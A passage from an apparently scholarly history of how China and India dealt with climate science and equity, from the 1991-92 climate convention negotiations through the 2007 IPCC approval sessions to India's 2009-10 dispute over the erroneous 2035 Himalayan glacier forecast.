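The rest of China's article would have required little of any country. Countries would adopt "appropriate" laws, educate the public and develop technology, and developing countries would get access to money and equipment. Yang reports that the delegation strongly opposed targets and timetables and wanted a general framework without specific duties. Its head, Sun Lin, told the session that governments should leave serious differences for later negotiations and take appropriate steps in light of updated scientific knowledge.

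On the same day in Beijing, ministers adopted the Beijing Ministerial Declaration on Environment and Development, which China forwarded to the organizers of the Rio summit (United Nations, *Letter dated 91/08/06 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 1991). The declaration had 32 points and represented 41 developing countries (Union of International Associations, *Encyclopedia of World Problems*). The ministers held developed countries responsible for damaging the global environment since the Industrial Revolution. China had now put its 1990 guidelines on historical blame into a joint position, which was harder for Western governments to dismiss as the complaint of one large coal-burning country.

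### India's ceiling on emissions per person

India's chief negotiator, Chandrashekhar Dasgupta, was also one of the committee's four vice-chairmen. He introduced a complete Indian draft treaty at the opening meeting in Geneva. Chakravarthi Raghavan, who reported on the meeting for the magazine *Third World Resurgence*, recorded Dasgupta's argument in detail.

Dasgupta said that greenhouse gases caused global warming only because some countries emitted too much of them per person. If everyone had emitted as little as people in the Third World, "the world would not today have faced the threat of global warming". He argued that developed countries were therefore responsible for the additional warming and had to correct it, and that having the most money and technology reinforced their obligation. In his view, poor countries had no legal responsibility to act in the near future, but they might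 take measures if rich countries paid the full extra cost.

He proposed a common ceiling, with emissions per person falling in rich countries and rising in poor ones until the two were equal. India's draft applied this to carbon dioxide and added that the formula should account for each country's net emissions during the twentieth century. Developed countries would hold their emissions at 1990 levels by 2000 and then cut them by at least 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent by 2005, with the figure to be negotiated.

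The ceiling would eventually have applied to India too. Dasgupta said that developing countries "will have to accept obligations as soon as" they reached it. He called the responsibility "common but differentiated", and the difference was partly one of timing. How soon India would have to act depended on the level of the ceiling, which India's draft left to "future scientific findings".

France proposed that emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels converge at 0.35 tonnes of carbon per person a year by 2030, which it said would cut the world total by more than half. The figures from India's dispute with the World Resources Institute give a rough idea of what this meant. The average American emitted about 4.9 tonnes and would have had to cut that by more than nine-tenths. The average Indian emitted about 0.2 tonnes, leaving out deforestation, and could have nearly doubled that before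 reaching the limit. Lai puts China's total in 1990 at half the American one, which works out at a little over 0.5 tonnes per person, so China would already have been above the limit.

China's article on obligations contained no ceiling, although Sun Lin praised the Indian paper and said that it "to a large extent reflected a common view". The more obvious reason is that China did not want numerical commitments of any kind in the treaty. Another may be that convergence suited India much better than it suited China, unless the ceiling was high or the credit for low emissions earlier in the century was large.

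Raghavan reported that the French delegate had "objective sympathy" for India's approach. France stood to benefit from a per-person target because it had already cut its carbon dioxide emissions by nearly 30 percent since 1980. Requiring every rich country to cut by the same percentage from a recent year would have given France no credit for that reduction. The 34 small island countries for which Vanuatu spoke also gave the Indian paper broad support, so the dispute was not simply between North and South.

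In the same speech, Dasgupta called for commitments on research because of "large gaps and uncertainties in scientific understanding". This was consistent with blaming the rich countries, since a government can be confident about who emitted most of the gas and unsure how much warming will follow. The combination was also convenient, because confidence about the cause supported India's claim on the rich countries while uncertainty about the effects gave poor countries a reason to wait. Despite this uncertainty, India asked rich countries to stabilize their emissions within nine years, which it could not have done in good faith if it thought the danger was imaginary.

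India's demand for equity depended on its qualified acceptance of the science. China's record is thinner because its guidelines on historical responsibility are known through later scholars, and its treaty proposals contain few statements about the climate itself. These sources do show that China asked for equity before it said much about the science in public, so its later emphasis on fairness did not replace a failed scientific argument.

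### From proposals to Article 3

China's 1990 guidelines contained the main idea of common but differentiated responsibilities, and Lai credits China with a pioneering role in the principle, but several governments were using similar words by June 1991. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) called for "differentiated responsibility" in *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), dated 4 June. Norway, a rich oil exporter, wrote of "the common but differentiated responsibility of countries" in a paper released on 10 June. India submitted its draft on 12 June.

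The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" appealed to governments that disagreed about why responsibilities should differ. India based the difference mainly on how much a country had emitted, and secondarily on its ability to pay, so in its view a rich country owed something for its past conduct. Norway wanted groups of countries to take on different commitments according to their level of economic development. Under this approach, a rich country had to do more only because it could afford to, and its duty would shrink as other countries became rich.

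At the third session, in Nairobi in September, representatives of 45 states spoke on the principles (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, 1991). By December the secretariat had assembled the competing texts in the *Consolidated Working Document* (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, 1991), with square brackets around disputed wording. The document contained most of what India had asked for and some claims that went further. One clause read, "All inhabitants of the planet have an equal right to the atmosphere". Two alternative clauses would have required countries that damaged the environment by changing the climate to compensate those that suffered.

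| Point at issue | Draft of December 1991 | Treaty of May 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per person | Carbon dioxide emissions to converge at "a common per capita level" | No convergence; the preamble notes that developing countries' emissions per person are still relatively low |
| Past emissions | Developed countries produced most emissions and "have the main responsibility" | The preamble notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries |
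| Damage | Compensation from the countries that caused it | No compensation, but help for vulnerable developing countries with the costs of adaptation |
| Leadership | Developed countries "shall take the lead", as one option | Developed countries "should take the lead" |
| Growth in poor countries | Their net emissions "must grow" | The preamble notes that their share of world emissions will grow |

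Developed countries acknowledged their past emissions but rejected the conclusion that India and China drew from them. According to the final text, quoted in Global Issues' *UN Framework Convention on Climate Change*, developed countries produced the largest share of "historical and current global emissions". Governments put this sentence in the preamble, which creates no obligations, and left out the words "main responsibility". Countries harmed by climate change could therefore cite it as an agreed fact but not as an admission of liability.

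Under Article 3, parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". "Accordingly", developed countries should take the lead. The phrase "and respective capabilities" let a rich government explain its lead by its wealth alone, while India and China could still use the word "responsibilities" to explain it by past emissions, so both sides could find the principle they wanted in the text.

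The United States also kept binding targets out of the treaty. The Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, wrote that the United States had succeeded in "single-handedly deleting" them. That probably overstates the American role, if Yang is right that China also opposed targets. India had wanted targets for developed countries, so China's position on this point was closer to the American one than to India's, though for different reasons. The American government did not want to be bound at the time, while China, judging by its conduct in the following years, feared a precedent that might later be applied to developing countries.

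China and India gave up the convergence formula and the language of blame, but they avoided binding limits on their own emissions and gained a principle they could cite at every later summit. In *India's New Climate Statecraft*, Nachiappan describes India's diplomacy in this period as defensive and notes that the principle gave it legal cover for rejecting commitments that conflicted with development. This is a fair account of what the treaty achieved for India, but India's opening offer was not purely defensive, because it proposed a ceiling that would one day apply to India itself.

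### Scientific uncertainty and precaution

Governments acknowledged in the preamble that there are "many uncertainties in predictions of climate change", especially about its timing, size and regional patterns. Others besides China and India also wanted this recognized. Norway had written that "major uncertainties" remained about the extent and effects of climate change, and that research on them deserved high priority. The United States wanted further measures to depend on thorough assessments by the IPCC and other bodies. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, told negotiators at Nairobi that the major uncertainties included how societies would develop, how the earth would respond, and when and how strongly the climate would change.

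Governments disagreed over what to do in the meantime. The small island states wanted immediate action, and Mostafa Tolba urged the Nairobi session to proceed without delay despite the uncertainties. Governments settled on a precautionary principle in Article 3. If climate change threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of "full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing measures against it. In December, "cost-effective" was still in brackets before "measures". Under the final text, policies should be cost-effective and take account of different social and economic conditions, which let both rich and poor governments decide that a particular measure cost too much.

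By signing the convention, China and India accepted the preamble's fairly definite statement that human activities have been "substantially increasing" greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this "will result on average in an additional warming" (United Nations, 1992). The preamble does not say that people had caused the warming already recorded. The IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995, so no government had to take a position on attribution to join the treaty. China would contest the strength of the 1995 finding in the following decade.

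## China's objections to attribution and its later acceptance, 2001–2007

In January 2001 governments met in Shanghai to approve the physical-science volume of the IPCC's Third Assessment Report. The volume went further than the 1995 report, concluding that people had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In IPCC usage, "likely" meant a chance of at least two in three.

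Lu Xuedu, a delegate from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, objected that the IPCC was supposed to report objectively but "tends to fix the conclusion first and then find evidence" for it. According to Down To Earth's *The Chinese position* (2001), Chinese representatives also complained that the panel ignored scientists who attributed the warming to normal climate fluctuations. Lu was questioning the cause of the danger, whereas the geographer Zhao Songqiao had doubted its size in 1992.

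### How far Lu spoke for China

The quotation comes from a short item in Down To Earth, the Delhi magazine that Anil Agarwal founded. Its editors sympathized with China on fairness and had little reason to invent a Chinese attack on the science. But according to the same item, the IPCC left China's contribution out of the report, a claim that is hard to reconcile with who was running the session.

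Ding Yihui and John Houghton of Britain chaired it together, according to an IPCC press advisory (2001). Ding became the first director of China's National Climate Center in 1994 and built up a network of 700 scientists there, according to *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023). In Shanghai he told reporters that global warming might be to blame for a record drought that had cut China's grain harvest by 10 percent. McDonald's Associated Press dispatch, *U.N. Report Warns of Global Warning* (2001), quoted Ding and mentioned no Chinese dissent. Because a short news story leaves out a great deal, this doesn't refute the Indian report, but it doesn't support it either.

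Delegates from about 100 governments reviewed the summary line by line and approved it unanimously, according to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001). China could have held out but did not, though as the host country, with one of its own scientists in the chair, it had particular reason not to block the report. Lu probably said what the magazine printed, but it is much less clear whether the rest of his delegation agreed with him.

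His complaint was awkward for China's own diplomats. Since 1990 their guidelines had blamed rich countries for past emissions, and that claim fails if the warming is natural. A government concerned only with its claims on the West would have welcomed a firmer finding. Lu may simply have believed what he said, or officials may have worried more about having to cut China's emissions than about what others owed. Negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol had broken down two months earlier, and forecasters expected most future growth in emissions to come from developing countries, which the protocol did not bind. Tangen, Heggelund and Buen (2001) noted in *China's Climate Change Positions* that China had consistently refused to discuss numerical limits for such countries. They traced its position partly to the expected costs, and also to "high politics" and tactics. Doubt about the cause of warming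 could help justify China's refusal to discuss limits.

By December 2001, Lu was telling the state press how China had worked to meet its commitments under the climate convention, in an article carried by the China Education and Research Network (2001). He could say this without having changed his mind about the science.

### Paris: the cause of the warming

For the Fourth Assessment Report, the authors wanted to raise the attribution finding from "likely" to "very likely", a chance of more than nine in ten. Governments met in Paris from 29 January to 1 February 2007 to consider the wording. Qin Dahe, the head of the China Meteorological Administration, co-chaired Working Group I with the American Susan Solomon, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers UN environmental talks. He was responsible for guiding the finding through the session, but China's delegation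 resisted it. An official notice from the Beijing Climate Center says he also led that delegation, which included experts from the foreign ministry.

Accounts differ on how strongly China resisted the sentence on human causation. In Resilience's *Global warming obstructionism* (2007), an unnamed participant complained during the session that China was "the only country" opposing it. By this account, the Chinese held up the meeting for an hour and then gave way. In an Associated Press story that the Hellenic Communication Service reposted, the delegates Leonard Fields of Barbados and Washington Zhakata of Zimbabwe also said that China had resisted strong wording. Scientific American's *Science by Committee* (2007) gives a milder account, in which a participant said that Canada and Saudi Arabia also had concerns about particular wordings and Arthur Petersen of the Dutch delegation called the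 spirit "cooperative".

John Stone, a member of the IPCC's bureau, was in the room. In later testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca, he could not recall any government managing to change a statement of uncertainty, but he did recall that the Chinese had tried to alter a passage comparing the human contribution to warming with the sun's, and had got some text removed.

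These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Stone described what changed and the others described what China attempted. China's resistance is fairly well established, but only one witness, who was anonymous and irritated, said that it stood alone and did so for an hour. The account of the passage on the sun depends on Stone's memory, though he spoke publicly under his own name and played down the passage's importance.

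The deletion removed a comparison but left the numbers, which, as Stone pointed out, anyone could still read from the graphs. The approved summary puts the net effect of human activity since 1750 at 1.6 watts per square metre of the earth's surface, and the effect of changes in the sun at 0.12. By these figures, the human effect was about thirteen times as large, although both have wide margins of error.

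China approved a stronger finding in 2007 than the one Lu had criticized in 2001. Six more years of research could have persuaded its officials, or they could have given way to avoid being isolated. Participants told Scientific American that the United States, long the most prominent objector, had become "very much more constructive". With Washington no longer objecting, China would have attracted all the attention if it had kept fighting the sentence. Giving way after an hour looks more like what Johnston calls social influence than persuasion, since nobody reported that the authors had shown the Chinese anything new in that time.

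### Brussels: confidence in the observed effects

Working Group II met in Brussels in April to approve its summary on the impacts of warming. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), written by reporters in the room, is a much better record than the scattered accounts from Paris.

The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. On the IPCC's scale this meant at least nine chances in ten of being right, while "high confidence" meant about eight in ten. China, with Saudi Arabia's support, asked to lower the rating to "high". France, Britain, the United States, Germany and several others wanted to keep "very high".

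The authors defended it by explaining how they had combined their evidence. Several independent lines of research supported the same conclusion, and each deserved high confidence by itself. If two such lines each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, so confidence that at least one is right rises to 96 percent. The argument works only if the errors are independent. Two studies that rely on the same faulty temperature records can easily both be wrong.

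China was still objecting early on the last morning, and told the session that scientists in its delegation disagreed with the confidence level. The authors replied that if delegates removed the word "very", a footnote must state that the authors did not accept the change. They called it unprecedented for a government to question sound and widely used methods in this way, and asked to record a formal protest. The United States then suggested leaving out the confidence level altogether. Delegates left it out, along with the footnote that Japan and the authors had requested.

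Accounts by people who were not in the room are less exact. Pick-upau (2007), an environmental group's website, implied that governments had adopted the phrase "high confidence". South Africa's Mail & Guardian, which interviewed an IPCC author, listed Russia among the countries that wanted a lower level of confidence, while the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded only China and Saudi Arabia asking for this. The approved sentence has no qualification, so a reader unaware of the dispute could take it as more certain than the draft, although campaigners saw the outcome as a serious weakening.

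Some of China's other objections in Brussels improved the text. In a passage on oceans, lakes and rivers, the draft gave "very high confidence" to a general statement, although two of its three examples were rated only "high". China asked why, Australia agreed that caution was wise, and the group lowered the rating. China also questioned a statement that "more than 90%" of some 29,000 sets of observations were consistent with warming. After the authors clarified the figures, delegates changed the wording to "more than 89%". Such a small correction suggests that somebody in the delegation had read the chapters closely.

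Other requests are harder to explain as a concern for accuracy. China wanted to delete the statement that the oceans were becoming more acidic, but a shorter version stayed in. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia succeeded in removing a paragraph on how researchers could now calculate the emissions cuts needed to avoid particular impacts. China and Saudi Arabia also tried to remove a paragraph saying that adaptation alone would not be enough. The group kept the paragraph but dropped its sentence on the need for mitigation. None of these passages assigned cuts to China, but a government that expected pressure to reduce its emissions had reason to dislike any text that linked specific damage to specific cuts.

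The United States removed at least as much. It had a list of the regions and systems most at risk deleted over the objections of Germany, France, South Africa, Japan and others, saying that it had no problem with the substance but that the points appeared elsewhere. Chris Field, an American lead author, thought his country's officials had behaved appropriately. According to DeSmogBlog (2007), he said that they had wanted firm support for every point, whereas other governments, led by China and Saudi Arabia, had actively sought to edit the summary. Judging by the session record, the difference was smaller than he suggested.

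### Bangkok: the cost of cuts and the history of emissions

Governments approved the last of the three summaries, Working Group III's on mitigation, in Bangkok on 4 May, after negotiating until 4:16 that morning. The main disputes involving China were about money and responsibility. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 April* (2007) gives the positions and the results.

| Subject | What China wanted | What governments approved |
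|---|---|---|
| Cost of mitigation in 2030 | A lower rating than "much evidence" for the estimated range | "Medium" evidence |
| Emissions before 1970 | Figures from a 2006 report by Oak Ridge, an American laboratory | The rise in concentrations since pre-industrial times, without the Oak Ridge figures |
| Past emissions and future cuts | With India and Argentina, sympathy for Brazil's request to name "past emissions" in a heading | A footnote, in China's words, on "historical GHG emissions since pre-industrial times" |
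| Cuts available in buildings | With India, no statement that over half were in developing countries | Statement removed |
| Cheapest route to a target | A warning that the models ignore equity | Warning added |
| Who takes part | "Wider participation" instead of "a larger share of global emissions", in a statement that costs are higher without it | "Greater cooperative efforts" can reduce costs |

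China had a reasonable case for lowering the rating given to the draft's cost estimate. The draft estimated that the effect of stabilizing greenhouse gases on world output in 2030 would range from a 3 percent loss to a small gain. The 3 percent figure applied to the strictest targets, concentrations of 445 to 535 parts per million, and came from 11 studies. Germany, the United States and five other countries opposed lowering the rating. But when Australia asked about the table behind the estimate, the authors explained that the literature on these targets could support only a range, without a middle value. China, which expected to bear some of the cost, had noticed a real weakness that governments keen on strict targets were ready to overlook.

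The mitigation authors also had their own way of expressing uncertainty. They judged that probabilities made little sense where the outcome depended on human choices, so they rated how far studies agreed and how much evidence there was (IPCC 2007). China, India and South Africa pointed out that in some languages "evidence" can mean complete proof. After a long argument about wording rather than national interests, delegates added a dictionary definition in a footnote.

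China, Cuba and Britain wanted more data on emissions before 1970 because these came overwhelmingly from countries that were already industrialized. The United States, Canada and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, objected that the underlying report did not contain the Oak Ridge figures. They were right about the procedure, since the summary had to match the chapters. But under that rule, by choosing the starting year, the authors had already decided how much of the history ministers would read.

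Journalists in Bangkok had less information. Claims Journal's *IPCC Delegates Hammer Out Climate Change Report in Thailand* (2007) reported German objections to China's position, while Chinese delegates did not discuss it in public. Environmentalists there thought critics were treating Beijing unfairly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin is far more complete, but even its reporters could often record only that a compromise had emerged from "informal consultations". Delegates settled the rating for costs this way, so nobody outside the small group knows whether the authors were convinced or just tired. *Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, says that authors and delegates leave frustrated and remember the text they lost. Participants' later accounts therefore also need to be read with care, since people whose text has just been cut have more reason to call a reporter.

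The Bangkok record includes no Chinese objection to the finding that people had caused the warming. China's footnote on historical emissions depended on this finding. The three months since Paris were too short for much new evidence about the climate to emerge, but the subject under discussion had changed. In Paris, a strong finding on human causation could increase the pressure on China, whose emissions were about to overtake America's, whereas in Bangkok it supported the case that other countries should cut first.

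### Climate policy at home

Meteorologists led China's climate group from 1990 until 1998, when the government reorganized it and put the State Development Planning Commission in charge of coordination. The government changed the group's membership again in 2003, when the commission became the National Development and Reform Commission. Zhuang writes in *Understanding China's climate policy* that the planners then led the negotiating team with the foreign ministry. The meteorologists remained responsible for China's IPCC work. According to the Beijing Climate Center, their agency organized the expert review of the draft 2007 report, held seminars with officials from other departments and selected the comments that China submitted.

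Planners took charge of climate policy in 1998, a year after Kyoto and three years before Shanghai. They were in charge both when Lu attacked the attribution finding and when China approved a stronger one, so the transfer cannot explain the change in China's position. It does show that by 1998 the leadership regarded climate change mainly as a question of energy and growth.

Zhuang Guiyang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought that the IPCC's 2001 report had changed official attitudes. Before Kyoto took effect in 2005, he wrote, China had treated climate change as a matter of diplomacy, but when the report came out "the government realised its value" and Chinese academics took a larger part in the next one. If so, the report that Lu said started from its conclusion also led Beijing to take the IPCC seriously. Zhuang did not name any officials who had changed their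 minds, and "value" could just as easily mean usefulness to negotiators as truth. He also admitted that China had no clear view on what concentration of greenhouse gases would be dangerous, which he blamed on the limits of Chinese research.

China's climate research was expanding. In December 2006, a few weeks before the Paris session, the science ministry, the meteorological administration and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the country's first National Assessment Report on Climate Change. It warned that without countermeasures, harvests of wheat, rice and maize could fall by as much as 37 percent in the second half of the century. Chinese scientists had written the report for their own government, so officials in Beijing could not easily dismiss it as foreign. Lu, by then a senior official in the science ministry's office for global environmental affairs, included it in a presentation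 on China's climate research, but still listed the need to "reduce uncertainties" and improve the models.

The national assessment suggests that China's government was more worried about climate change than it admitted in Paris and Brussels, but the comparison is inexact. The crop forecast concerned the future, whereas in Paris China disputed the cause of past warming, and in Brussels it disputed the effects already visible. A cautious official could have believed the forecast and still thought "very high confidence" too strong for the observations.

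In June 2007, a month after Bangkok, the government issued its National Climate Change Programme, prepared by the planning commission. In it, the government accepted that climate change threatened Chinese farming, water supplies and coasts, and insisted that developed countries take the lead, but set no ceiling on China's emissions. The programme's best-known target, to use 20 percent less energy per unit of output by 2010, was already in the Five-Year Plan. Stephan Singer of the conservation group WWF had told reporters in Bangkok that he wished many industrialized countries would adopt the same goal, according to Claims Journal. But saving energy also reduced air pollution and dependence on imported fuel, so the target is weak evidence of what the leadership believed about the climate.

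### Chinese scientists in the IPCC

Only three Chinese scientists had full roles in the working group reports of the first assessment, and another six were contributing authors, who supply material for particular passages. The number of Chinese participants rose to 43 in the fifth assessment and was 37 in the sixth, or 60 including that cycle's special reports and technical papers. Gao (2016) instead counted the lead authors whom the government had recommended since the panel's founding, and found more than 100. Chinese scientists also co-chaired Working Group I for four cycles in a row: Ding in the third, Qin in the fourth and fifth, and Zhai Panmao in the sixth.

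These figures make learning through participation plausible. Lead authors spend several years reading the literature and answering reviewers, and some then run institutes or advise ministries at home. Qin, for example, headed a government agency. But many other countries' author teams also grew, so the rise in China's numbers overstates how much its influence on the reports increased.

It is also unclear whether participation changed the government's view or followed from it. Governments nominate authors, and a government that has decided the reports matter will nominate more of them. In Zhuang's account, official interest came first and the increase in authors followed. The co-chairs are an even weaker guide to official belief. Ding held the post when Lu made his accusation, and Qin held it when his own delegation contested the finding on human causation. Later acceptance did not depend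 on rising participation either. Fewer Chinese participants worked on the sixth assessment's main reports than on the fifth's, yet China joined the other governments in approving the statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". Showing that participation changed the government's mind would require letters, minutes or memoirs in which officials explain that a Chinese author had convinced them.

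China's acceptance remained incomplete and uneven after 2007. Dialogue Earth's *A perspective on doubts* describes Chinese scholars who still argued that the consensus neglected natural causes, and says they offered no new evidence. In early 2010 Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, told a press conference in Delhi that some scientists still attributed the warming to natural cycles. Many observers saw this as an attempt to win concessions from the Obama administration, according to Physics Today's *China's change on climate change*. Gao wrote that acceptance of the science had "gradually deepened", and cited China's role at the 2015 Paris conference as a sign that the government now agreed not to use a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay, a principle in a treaty China had signed in 1992.

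## India and the error about Himalayan glaciers, 2009–2010

In November 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, called the IPCC "alarmist" about Himalayan glaciers. The panel's 2007 report on impacts contained a forecast that the glaciers might be gone by 2035, and within ten weeks the panel's leaders admitted that it had no proper basis. But Ramesh had also said that no conclusive evidence linked the state of the glaciers to global warming, and the admission did not support that claim. His government was meanwhile setting up a network of Indian scientists to make its own assessment of climate change, so the episode is a chance to see whether a government accepts the science more easily when its own scientists report it.

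### How 2035 got into the report

The 2007 chapter on Asia said that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking faster than any others in the world. It called the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "very high" if the earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, saying that the total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, so the area supposedly left in 2035 was about three times the area that existed in 2007.

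*Drilling Down* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traced the second sentence to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who estimated that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink to a total of 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 an article on the Himalayas in the Delhi magazine *Down To Earth* printed the year as 2035. The article also forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, and attributed this to a study by a commission that the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain worked for. His unpublished report for the commission gave no such date, and he later disowned the forecast.

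The IPCC chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a *New Scientist* article. Banerjee and Collins think the chapter's writers copied *Down To Earth* and added the WWF reference when a reviewer asked for more sources. They call this speculation, but *Down To Earth* and the chapter share an error that is good evidence for it. Both say the Pindari glacier retreated 135 metres a year, because somebody divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. WWF printed the correct figure of about 23 metres.

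Reviewers of the second draft noticed problems. Where the draft gave the glaciers' remaining area, David Saltz commented, "You just said it will disappear." The authors replied that they had missed this, but left the sentence unchanged. Japan's government twice questioned how probable the melting was. The authors answered eight comments on the section by saying they had revised it, but in five cases they had changed nothing. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author for Working Group I, says he warned the panel in 2006. According to RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, his own working group had written 45 sound pages on snow and ice that the Asia chapter could have drawn on instead.

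The forecast was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so the delegates in Brussels never debated it. Governments, including India's, accepted it along with the rest of the chapters.

Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that Himalayan glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999 to vanish by 2035. Dokriani, for example, a small glacier in the Indian state of Uttarakhand, lost at most 3.2 million cubic metres of water a year in the 1990s, or about 55 centimetres across its 5.76 square kilometres. At that rate, its thickest ice, which was about 120 metres deep, would last roughly two centuries.

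### What Raina got right and wrong

The Dokriani figures come from *Himalayan Glaciers*, a discussion paper that India's environment ministry published in November 2009. Its author, V. K. Raina, was a retired deputy head of the Geological Survey of India who had studied glaciers since the 1950s. According to *The predictive state* (Mahony, 2014), Ramesh had heard talk among Indian glaciologists that the 2035 date was wrong, and personally asked Raina to review the Indian research.

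Raina did not mention the IPCC or the year 2035 in the paper, but he correctly rejected forecasts that the Siachen glacier would be gone in 50 years and the Gangotri glacier in about 35. He also wrote that Himalayan glaciers were not retreating at an "abnormal" rate compared with some in Alaska and Greenland. Cogley and colleagues, who had no sympathy for the paper, agreed that Himalayan rates were not exceptional.

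Raina accepted that the glaciers were shrinking. He wrote that they had been in retreat since observations began in the mid-nineteenth century, and that "there are no two views about it". He argued that the retreat was not unusual, relying mostly on the behaviour of the snout, the lower end of a glacier. Gangotri's snout had retreated by about 20 metres a year until 2000 and hardly moved between 2007 and 2009. But a glacier can thin for years while its snout stays in place. The mass balance, which is the snow a glacier gains in a year minus the ice it loses, is a better guide. Raina reported that every glacier measured in India in the last three decades of the twentieth century had lost mass overall.

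He also reprinted satellite results from the Space Application Centre in Ahmedabad, covering 466 glaciers in three river basins:

| Basin | Glaciers | Area in 1962 (km²) | Area in 2001–04 (km²) | Loss of area | Estimated loss of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenab | 359 | 1,414 | 1,110 | 21% | 33% |
| Parbati | 88 | 488 | 379 | 22% | 27% |
| Baspa | 19 | 173 | 140 | 19% | 23% |
| Total | 466 | 2,077 | 1,628 | 21% | 31% |

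If these glaciers kept losing the same volume each year, they would last until about the 2090s. The table therefore refutes the 2035 date, but it hardly supports the view that nothing alarming was happening. Raina reasonably objected to such comparisons because the 1962 maps came from aerial photographs taken in winter, when snow hides the edge of the ice, which could make later retreat look larger than it was. But his own examples were biased in the other direction. Two of the three glaciers he chose to discuss at length, Siachen and Gangotri, were among the largest in India. In the Chenab basin, glaciers larger than ten square kilometres had lost 12 percent of their area, compared with 38 percent for those smaller than one.

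Raina was least convincing on the cause. He calculated that ice in the small Gara glacier took about 300 years to reach the snout from the upper part, and suggested that the snout might therefore be responding to the climate of that time. By the same reasoning, Gangotri would be responding to the climate of 6,000 years ago and Siachen to that of 15,000 years ago. Cogley and colleagues called the Siachen claim "no-less mistaken" than the 2035 date. Ice at the snout melts in the current summer's heat, however long ago it fell as snow. Raina's own record of Gangotri slowing down within a few years is also hard to reconcile with a delay of millennia.

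Raina had a better point about the lack of data. The weather station nearest Gangotri had been running only since 1999, and its readings showed no clear relation to the glacier's retreat. He concluded that it was "premature" to say that Himalayan glaciers were retreating abnormally because of global warming. Ten years of readings from one station could hardly have settled the matter either way. A critic quoted by The Independent called the paper "self-contradictory" and said, "If there is heat, ice is bound to melt." That is too simple, because a glacier can also shrink when less snow falls, which Raina thought was the main reason in India. But a changing climate may itself reduce snowfall.

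Later research confirmed that the date was wrong but that the glaciers were in danger. In 2014 the IPCC projected that Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45 percent by 2100 if the world warmed by 1.8°C, and by 68 percent if it warmed by 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*. A glaciologist writing for The Conversation in 2020 expected two-thirds of the ice to disappear by 2100 if governments missed their climate targets. In 2023 the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, a body in Kathmandu whose eight member states include India and China, reported that the region's glaciers had lost ice 65 percent faster in the 2010s than in the decade before. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that human influence was "very likely" the main driver of glacier retreat worldwide since the 1990s. That finding concerns glaciers in general and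 is consistent with Raina's observation that neighbouring glaciers can behave quite differently.

### Pachauri, Ramesh and the retraction

Ramesh wrote in his foreword that Raina's views were not the ministry's, but in public he went further than Raina had. He told the Guardian that there was "no conclusive scientific evidence" linking global warming to the state of the glaciers. He said he was ready to take on "the doomsday scenarios of Al Gore and the IPCC" and was concerned that these came from "western scientists". The false date, however, had passed through a Delhi magazine that quoted a Delhi glaciologist. Down To Earth reported that Indian ministries disagreed about how serious the melting was, so Ramesh did not speak for the whole government.

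Rajendra Pachauri, the Indian engineer and economist who chaired the IPCC, called Ramesh's statement "extremely arrogant" and the research "unsubstantiated". When the journalist Pallava Bagla reported on the paper for Indian television, Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". He also told Bagla that governments verified the IPCC's work, but they had only accepted the chapter containing the error, not approved it. According to Cogley and colleagues, Pachauri had recently repeated the forecast in good faith.

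By January 2010 the forecast had lost credibility. On 19 January, AFP quoted Ramesh as saying that it was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence". The next day the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs expressed regret that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied. They stood by the synthesis report's broader finding that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century and leave less water for people downstream. Pachauri refused to apologize personally or resign. He told the Guardian, in an interview reposted by Common Dreams (2010), that nobody could hold him responsible for every word of a 3,000-page report.

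For a few weeks Ramesh seemed to be using the error to discredit the IPCC. On 4 February he said that India would not go by "climate evangelists" like Pachauri, and his ministry might stop funding the IPCC and Pachauri's research institute in Delhi, according to Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* (2010). But The Hindu also quoted him telling reporters "I respect the IPCC" and saying only that a country of India's size could not depend on it alone. In a written answer to members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on 24 February, he used the IPCC's own phrase, "poorly substantiated estimates". In March he told the upper house that India had full confidence in Pachauri and would resist any attempt to remove him, according to ENVIS Kerala.

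Having an Indian chairman of the IPCC was useful to India, which had reason to protect him. The Hindustan Times reported in the same week that Ramesh thought Western countries had used the IPCC's report to press India to accept emission targets. This explains why he might dislike an alarming forecast, but such a forecast could also help India. Ramesh often said that no country was more vulnerable to climate change, and vanishing glaciers would have strengthened that claim. His rejection of the date is therefore poor evidence of a bargaining motive, particularly as the date was wrong. His use of Raina's much weaker argument about the cause of the glaciers' retreat, a month before the Copenhagen summit, is better evidence of such a motive.

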